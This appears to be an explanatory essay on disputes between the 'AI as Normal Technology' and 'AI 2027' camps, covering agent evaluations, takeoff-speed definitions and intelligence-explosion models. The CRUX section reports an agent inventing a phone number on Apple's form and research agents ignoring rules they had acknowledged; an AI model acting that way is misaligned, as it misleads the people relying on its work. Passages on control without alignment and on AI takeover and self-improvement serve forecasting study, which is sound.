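Two long pieces about the future of AI were published within two weeks of each other in April 2025. "AI 2027" imagines AI overtaking people at every task by the end of 2027, and "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI is "normal technology". Many readers have treated them as opposite ends of a scale. The word "normal" has caused a good deal of trouble, though it should cause less than "understand" because Narayanan and Kapoor have explained several times what they mean by it.

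### Electricity was normal too

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still change how almost everyone lives. They reject the idea, common to utopian and dystopian visions, that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent.

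Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that current AI is a tool, not a humanlike intelligence. The prediction is that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. The prescription is that people should keep control of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Someone could easily accept the description but reject the prediction if they think today's chatbots are tools but expect something very different by 2035. So when a critic says that AI isn't normal technology, it helps to ask which of the three the critic denies.

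The prediction depends on a distinction between inventing a technology and diffusing it. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. People and businesses then adopt the products, and finally adapt their habits, organizations and laws to them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk illustrate the first three stages with large language models, an AI code editor and people using AI to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

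A slow transformation is therefore compatible with very fast technical progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people that summer. They found this strange, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They added that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view either.

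### A country of researchers in a data center

The other piece, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario about an invented company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI systems that can do AI research. In early 2026 these systems make its work on algorithms 50% faster. By January 2027 they can triple the pace, and every researcher manages a team of AIs. Over the rest of that year, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing AI 2027* puts superintelligence in early 2028.

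Research comes first in this story because better research would produce AIs that are better at research, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained on the Lawfare podcast that a "superhuman coder", as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper, would considerably improve research productivity. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that the loop would avoid most of the physical obstacles to automation, such as the time it takes to build factories and the regulations that apply to them. The result would be a data center full of superintelligences in a world that had otherwise hardly changed.

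The title misled some readers about the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which each thought the chance was 50 percent, were later. The medians at publication were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Thomas Larsen. They also thought the changes they assign to 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

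### Readers who take "normal" to mean "minor"

Some people consider "normal technology" a misnomer because the phrase makes them think of smartphones, autocorrect and video recommendations. They say that if chief executives one day leave most of their big decisions to AI systems, that will be like science fiction, and nobody should call it normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with every detail of that future. The subscript gambit separates the two uses of "normal". A technology is normal₁ if it changes life about as much as autocorrect did, and normal₂ if its effects arrive gradually, through people and institutions, as those of electricity did. Both sides can accept that AI is not normal₁. If the critic also expects the changes to take decades, the two sides disagree only about the title, and the dispute is wholly verbal.

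The same complaint sometimes contains a real disagreement that defining "normal" won't resolve. When machines took over physical work, people moved into jobs that depended on their brains. Someone may doubt that there will be other work to move into when machines take over those jobs too, and so expect a much harsher break than electricity caused.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of the blame for the confusion. They write in their guide that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". They kept the adjective to signal that they oppose treating AI as an exception. The title of their previous book, *AI Snake Oil*, didn't help. Watters (2026) observes in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling AI normal is very different, at least rhetorically, from calling it snake oil. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal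 of legal scholarship, predicted that the phrase would "lead to constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan was still explaining it in July 2026, when he said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, that he and Kapoor don't mean that AI is like a hammer or a toothbrush, and that people who hear "normal" tend to assume they know what it means.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological" and say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. If no technology could count as abnormal, it would be hard to see what we learn by calling AI normal. But they also admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and think this more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan's keynote makes a similar exception for any future "discontinuity". The thesis therefore rules something out, although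 readers can't tell what from the word "normal" alone.

The phrase "human ability" causes similar trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to perfect human forecasting. They answered that he had missed their point, because they count tools and training as part of human ability. He was comparing AI with a brain rather than with a trained team that has software. If both sides drop the phrase, they can ask how well AI will forecast compared with such a team, which a tournament can test.

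Disputes about how fast people are "adopting" AI are partly verbal too. Enthusiasts point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor call that deployment, and reserve "diffusion" for what people do with a tool and how often. Their 2025 guide gives much less impressive figures for diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. Both sides can accept all of these figures and still disagree about how soon heavy use follows easy access, which is a factual question.

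### A two-day search for disagreement

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a workshop that came close to a real trial of the method of elimination. Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had been talking to both camps, spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which he, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised until they were satisfied it represented their views. *Asterisk* magazine published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

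In the joint essay, they still used the word "normal" in the first two of their 11 points of agreement, but they replaced most of what people had meant by it with predictions. They also defined "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which had meant different things to different people, as AI that learns, adapts and works autonomously at least as well as top humans, at virtually everything they do. They described such systems as faster and cheaper than people, and able to coordinate with one another.

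Under that definition, both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be one if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They can therefore state their disagreement without the word "normal", as a dispute over whether someone will develop and deploy strong AGI by about 2035. This dispute does well on Chalmers's two-way test. If both camps came to agree that this will happen, Narayanan and Kapoor would concede that their view had failed. If they came to agree that it won't, the AI 2027 authors would accept that AI will be normal for the next decade, though they think it might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last few kinds of work take a long time to automate.

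*AI is not a normal technology* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger theahura, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can come to do everything a human can do, but better. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines came to do most physical work. They would probably still call AI normal if that took a century and people kept control, so the dispute is also about the speed and course of automation.

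The other agreements were surprisingly specific:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat expert humans on every capability benchmark (standardized test) that the developers cited for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, it may still be unable to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.
- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep current ones away from autonomous control of critical systems.
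- Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits, and governments need experts of their own.
- Rapid improvements in AI that a company kept secret would be dangerous.

They also expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029. They wrote that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science".

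The agreement is less remarkable than it may sound, because the participants were looking for disagreements about the next few years, and they say that they "(wildly!)" disagree about the long run. People can make the same short-term predictions and still expect very different long-term outcomes.

### What they still disagree about

The joint essay and its footnotes give most of the dates. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately give no probabilities for their predictions. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail, because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other camp's worldview.

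| Question | Authors of AI 2027 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon, with no date given |
| When will AI handle everyday online tasks reliably? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| How long will people outperform AI in many jobs? | Until strong AGI | At least 50 years |
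| When will AI transform society? | Within a decade | Over decades |

One disagreement behind these dates is how well benchmark scores predict real automation. Both camps accept that there is a gap between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is so wide that a model could beat people at the software problems in SWE-Bench, a popular coding test, without being ready to replace software engineers. AI 2027 takes the gap to be narrower and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

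The two sides also disagree about whether the need for real-world feedback would hold automated research back. Both accept that when AI automates one part of research, something else becomes the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a project's time and running experiments takes the other half, making the coding instantaneous only doubles the speed. AI 2027 includes the time for experiments in its estimates and still forecasts a dramatic acceleration once AI does all the research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important limits lie outside the system, in data that can only come from real-world use and in the slow work of building and deploying products, and that an AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design. This is why they hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement in their original essay, although Alexander had regarded it as central.

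The question of whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory is partly verbal. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. If that is part of the definition, strong AGI can't exist in a laboratory alone, and no experiment could show otherwise. AI 2027 uses the term for something that a computer could contain. Both sides can drop the term and ask whether a company could train a system that, on the first day anyone outside used it, would do most office jobs as well as the best people in them. Narayanan and Kapoor would say no, because they think a system has to learn such jobs through long contact with the world. On AI 2027's view, a company probably could within a decade or so. They disagree about what a system can learn before it is deployed, and they would still disagree about this if they agreed on a definition of AGI.

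The remaining disagreement is about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make institutions resilient enough to absorb unforeseen harms. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, and argue that keeping AI under control without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI 2027 accepts that claim about control for weaker systems, but expects other means of control to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, and so considers it extremely important to solve alignment first. Each policy depends on a prediction about whether control without alignment will last, and people can debate that prediction without using the word "normal".

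### Forty-five minutes of work and ten days of waiting

Researchers have since begun to study some of these questions experimentally. Narayanan and Kapoor helped to set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which gives AI agents a few long, messy tasks in the real world and closely studies what happens. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) explains why benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, which may inflate scores. But an agent may also fail a benchmark because a CAPTCHA blocks it or because each attempt has a tiny budget.

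In their first experiment, the researchers asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The coding was meant to be easy, because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle certificates, compliance forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review process. They gave the agent its own computer and accounts, told it that this was a test, and stepped in when it got stuck for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

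The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent already had the login details it couldn't find. The total cost was about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had answered. Partway through, the agent switched without prompting to a method of checking that cost $3 an hour instead of $35.

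The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, although it had asked the researchers for help earlier in the run. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing.

Each camp can find support here. The wait for Apple took over 300 times as long as the work, the kind of outside limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But although waiting delays each app, it doesn't limit how many an agent can submit at once, and Kapoor and colleagues were worried enough about mass submissions to warn Apple four weeks before they published. The agent also got through the sort of bureaucratic process that people expect AI to fail at. One success can't establish reliability, though. A system that publishes an app once, with people watching, may still fail one time in five, and the joint prediction about booking flights was about how often things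 go wrong.

### Can AI do AI research?

A second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), addressed the central disagreement more directly. It introduced a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the main question of a good unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

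They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers.

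The graders clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One of them wrote that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and leapt to the conclusion that no signal could work. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgment of the standard.** The agents tested good ideas on small, handpicked or artificial data, and presented weak negative results as findings.
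- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in some 15 rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- **Failure to start again.** On the second paper, the agent had discarded six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally new one.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
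- **Instruction drift.** The agents ignored rules that they had acknowledged earlier. Both papers exceeded the page limit, for which the conference would have rejected them unread.

The engineering went much better. The agents repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The same collaborators were more cautious about the papers, giving a median chance of 30 percent that they would earn at least a weak acceptance.

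The software that ran the agent may have been at fault, so the team repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own tools. This agent made most of the same mistakes but wasted its budget differently, spending all of it in just over two days.

The evidence has limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which may have influenced the design. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and newer models have since overtaken both of the models they did test. It is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If companies can make most of their progress by having agents repeatedly improve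 a measurable score, these failures may matter less than they seem.

The result is evidence that AI could not automate AI research in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence. The agents had time and money left and used them badly, and they weren't held up by regulators, customers or slow factories. This is a shortcoming of the AI system itself, of a kind that "AI 2027" predicts developers will fix. In its scenario, the AI of January 2027 is nearly as good as the top human experts at research engineering but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding what to study. The agents in the CRUX study were also much better at engineering than at judgment.

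The researchers had a small verbal dispute of their own about why the agents failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, some poor judgment and others "epistemic lock-in", meaning roughly that the agents got stuck on an early conclusion. They recognized that they disagreed partly because they didn't agree on what the words mean. Even if they agree about everything in the logs, they still have something to investigate, because the diagnoses suggest different remedies. Giving the problem to a fresh copy that knows nothing about the failed attempts should help if the agent is locked in, but the copy will do no better if the agent lacks good ideas.

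### Did AI discover new science "independently"?

The shared forecast that AI would be unable to independently discover new science in early 2029 began to look doubtful less than a year after the joint essay appeared. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. Gans (2026), in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, called it probably the biggest day of scientific advancement in history. Gans wrote that the papers were hard to evaluate, but that people discussing them placed many among the hardest and most significant results in mathematics. A few weeks earlier, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, had included Millennium Problems, famous problems with million-dollar prizes, among the things that AI could now solve.

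Whether the forecast has failed depends on what "independently" means, and the joint essay doesn't define it. The word could mean at least two things:

- **Independent₁:** the system finds the answer without a person supplying the main ideas.
- **Independent₂:** the system also decides which question is worth asking, works out what would count as an answer, and recognizes when it has one.

Gans and Aaronson credit AI itself with the results they describe, which suggests that it can make independent₁ discoveries in mathematics. But solving a Millennium Problem doesn't show that it can make independent₂ discoveries, because mathematicians had already decided that those problems mattered and stated them precisely. The CRUX agents were also given their questions, but they had to work out what evidence would answer them. They did this badly, though they were weaker models than the one that wrote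 the papers.

Someone could also defend the forecast by taking "science" to mean only sciences that need experiments, which would exclude mathematics. Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because an AI can check a proof without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the papers barely affect their argument about real-world feedback.

But they and their coauthors didn't write "experimental science", or say that choosing the question was what mattered. In November 2025, most people who read that AI wouldn't independently discover new science by early 2029 would have taken that to rule out what happened the following October. Graduate students often work on a problem that a supervisor chose, and nobody denies that they discovered the proof if the ideas were theirs. So on the ordinary reading the forecast has failed, at least for mathematics,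 more than two years before its deadline. AI 2027 had agreed to the early-2029 picture "only barely", so the failure is probably more awkward for the other side.

Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that some feat would change their minds, watch AI achieve it, and then name another feat. Redefining "independently" after the event would be an example. But a distinction made late can still be legitimate. Before 2026, hardly anyone had reason to separate solving a hard research problem from choosing one, because people who could do the first could usually do the second. We can tell a useful distinction from an excuse by asking for a new prediction that leaves out the disputed word. Narayanan and Kapoor could predict, for example, that in early 2029 no AI system will be able to pick its own question in biology, design the experiments and produce a result that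 specialists consider worth publishing. That prediction might conflict with AI 2027.

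## Will takeoff be fast?

In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after AIs triple the pace of one company's research, which most people would call a fast takeoff. People were arguing about takeoff speed long before the scenario was written. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, about a dozen definitions were in use by 2020, and researchers still haven't settled on one. The main definitions are based on clock time, economic growth, the gap between one project and the rest of the world, or continuity with past trends.

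### What "fast" can mean

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they take. A takeoff starts when a machine is roughly as intelligent as a human and ends when it is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It is slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. AI Impacts, a research group, thinks these speeds match common usage, but complains that people rarely make clear what would count as a takeoff.

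Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. At 3 percent growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve extraordinarily fast growth.

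Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued since 2008 about whether one project will get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself until nobody else could control it, a process he called "foom". Hanson expected many projects to advance together, with none of them far ahead. People often call Hanson's view "slow takeoff", although he thought machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months.

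Under the last definition, progress is continuous if it stays close to what people would have predicted from past progress, and discontinuous if many years' worth arrives at once. niplav (2024), in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, distinguishes this from speed, using a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson as an example. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human work to all of it, with a 10 percent chance of it taking less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. niplav considers that quite fast but not very discontinuous. Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* by comparing takeoff to Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimeter away.

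### One history, two speeds

Suppose world output grows by 12, 18, 24 and 30 percent in four successive years. Over the four years it grows by a factor of 1.12 × 1.18 × 1.24 × 1.30, or about 2.13. Output then doubles in the fifth year. Human-level AI appears at the start of the fifth year, and superintelligence follows ten days later.

| Definition | Takeoff is fast if | Verdict on this history |
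|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days | Fast |
| Christiano's growth test | Output doubles in one year before it has doubled over four | Slow |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson's dispute | One project outruns the rest of the world | Depends on who built the AI |
| Continuity | Progress leaps ahead of past trends | Fast for output, unknown for AI |

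The explanation for the last verdict is that growth had been rising by six percentage points a year, so the trend pointed to 36 percent in year five, not 100. But the story leaves out how AI had been improving before then.

A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Suppose governments ban human-level AI from the economy for 30 years while researchers gradually make it superintelligent. Output grows by 3 percent a year during the ban, then doubles within 12 months after governments lift it.

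Let "fast₁" mean fast by Bostrom's definition and "fast₂" mean fast by Christiano's. Two historians looking back on the first story could agree that takeoff was fast₁ but not fast₂. If they still argued over whether it was fast, their dispute would be wholly verbal.

Arguments about the future are rarely so tidy, partly because Christiano's test depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on how good it is. In an online chat about *Takeoff Speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. On that view there is no four-year doubling, partly because he expects regulators to get in the way. He thought that if AI could build houses cheaply, that would be illegal, as much housebuilding already is. Someone who shared his view of regulators but expected AI itself to improve gradually could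 also predict a takeoff that is fast₂.

A takeoff can also be slow by Christiano's test and still be startling. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output starts at about 1 percent of human output and triples every year while human output stays constant, the economy grows by about 2 percent in the first year, then by 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent. Output almost doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and a little growth in human output would complete that four-year doubling. The takeoff would then count as slow, although in its second year most people would notice only an economic boom.

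### When "slow" means sooner

A common complaint about the term "slow takeoff" is that people take it to mean that AI is a long way off. But a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense may reach superintelligence earlier than a fast one. Suppose superintelligence requires 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI helps throughout and doubles the pace every two years, researchers finish in less than seven years. If AI is no help until a breakthrough in year 15 lets it do the rest in a week, the takeoff is more sudden but comes eight years later.

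Christiano made a similar point when he wrote in his essay that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later. Yudkowsky was counting from 2021, while Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, so they had a small verbal dispute over "sooner". Yudkowsky also objected, more substantively, that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed. It depends on how intelligence improves, which was what they disagreed about.

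Some people prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff, or "soft" and "hard", which are less likely to suggest a distant date. But each pair still uses one distinction to cover several questions, and a smooth takeoff could be over in a year.

### What remains without the words

If people stop using "fast", "slow" and "takeoff", along with substitutes such as "hard" and "foom", they can still disagree about at least four things:

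- whether AI progress will jump, or whether each system will be only a little better than the one before;
- whether one company or country will gain a decisive lead;
- how much warning everyone else will have;
- whether AI research done by AI will speed itself up.

The answers can combine in many ways. Ten companies might suddenly reach superintelligence in the same week, or one company might pull ahead gradually over five years.

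Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed, at least in some sense, that the slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that its effect would be almost as large. He pointed out that an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile was almost able to sustain one but was of little use for producing power. He also argued that no company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas is worth 10 percent of Amazon, and that chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but have not come close to reaching the Moon.

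Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees. He argued that evolution didn't select animals for their ability to do science, so it could easily have missed small changes that would have made them much better at it. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, so they are less likely to miss such improvements. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still produced a small change with an enormous effect, so such changes exist, and nobody knows that AI developers will find only changes with modest effects. Although they agree on the facts about the animals, they disagree about what those facts are evidence for.

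So far, the record fits Christiano's view somewhat better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about a threshold that AI may not have reached yet. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Christiano also told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds.

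How much a lead is worth depends on the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress became ten times faster and the followers stayed four months behind, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues think a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one this way, though the spread of technology might prevent it. Christiano's essay argues against this on the grounds that a rival could have spent less money six months earlier on a weaker system and gained a large military advantage from it. Yudkowsky thought this argument assumed that the weaker system would have most of the stronger one's military value, which returns to the claim about jumps.

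People outside the leading companies may get little warning even if progress is gradual. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their AI systems internally first, so they could automate a large part of their research before anyone else knew. The amount of warning therefore depends partly on what companies are required to report. It also depends on how people react. Christiano expected everybody to be alarmed well before AI became incredibly powerful. Yudkowsky replied that governments facing Covid hadn't done most of the things he thought alarmed people would do.

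### AI that does AI research

The fourth disagreement is the easiest to express mathematically. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, asked what would happen if AI systems took over all of AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. Better software would let the same hardware run more AI researchers, which would improve the software further. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

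Eth and Davidson show how these forces compete in a toy model in which all research consists of writing papers. At first the hardware can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the hardware can then run two AIs. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling is 3 times as hard | Months | Papers needed if each doubling is 1.5 times as hard | Months |
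|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress fizzles out in the harder case, but in the easier case each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so any number of doublings takes less than eight months in total. Real progress would hit physical limits before then. The dividing line is where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, because the number of AIs also doubles each time.

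For the real world, Eth and Davidson use the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. To double software quality once, researchers must therefore multiply that total by 2^(1/r). Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice the labor is available, so the time it takes is multiplied by 2^(1/r − 1). The doublings speed up if r is above 1, slow down if it is below 1, and take equally long if it is exactly 1.

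Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson call the second case a fizzle, but software still becomes about 30 times better in less than a year. People who agreed on all these numbers could still have a verbal dispute over whether to call that an explosion.

Yudkowsky has compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. Christiano had argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, and Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour. Self-improvement does have a threshold like the reactor's, but crossing it need not be sudden. With an r of 1.01, each doubling takes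 only about 0.7 percent less time than the last. Such a small difference matters in a reactor because neutrons go through hundreds of generations in a minute. In AI research, a single training run can take three months, so the comparison works only if AI also makes each cycle much shorter.

Christiano accepted that AI research would speed itself up. He told Yudkowsky that once AI had doubled the whole field's speed, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. They disagreed about what would come before that, especially whether there would be years in which AI was a useful but unspectacular research assistant.

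### How large is r?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

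Differences in r within this range have large effects. By the formula above, the pace of progress grows in proportion to the quality of software raised to the power (1 − 1/r). For progress to become ten times faster, software has to become about 130 times better if r is 1.9, but a million times better if r is 1.2. The lower value leaves much more time for something to stop the acceleration, such as r falling below 1 as ideas run out.

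Ho and Whitfill say the evidence is weak because the data are poor and the models leave out important factors, and they want companies to run experiments instead. The experts in this debate are also a small group. Eth and Davidson coauthored the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill made the best-known attempt to find out whether computing power would limit the speed of takeoff.

### The computing power objection

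AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more computers, most of them might spend their time waiting for a turn. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as a question about how easily labor can replace computing power. They write research effort F as a combination of research computing power K and labor L:

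F = [γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well one input can replace the other. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and labor grows a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no further increase in labor could make it fully double.

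When σ is above 1, an explosion requires roughly that r be above 1. When σ is below 1, labor soon stops helping, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. If companies readily swap computing power for researchers, or the reverse, when prices change, σ is high. This approach gave a σ of 2.58.

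But the models were also growing, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could run on models close in size to its best ones. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

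Data from the same companies over the same years therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether we assume that researchers need large experiments or only a lot of computing. Neither number deserves much confidence, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of what it used for training. The paper is more useful for showing that the two sides should be arguing about how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might learn to do it better.

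Computing power is only one possible obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers shortages of data and of human labor for whatever AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concentrates on human labor. In its model, better technology increases the research that each unit of computing power can produce and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves open whether computing power for experiments or training would slow progress.

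### The evidence in 2026

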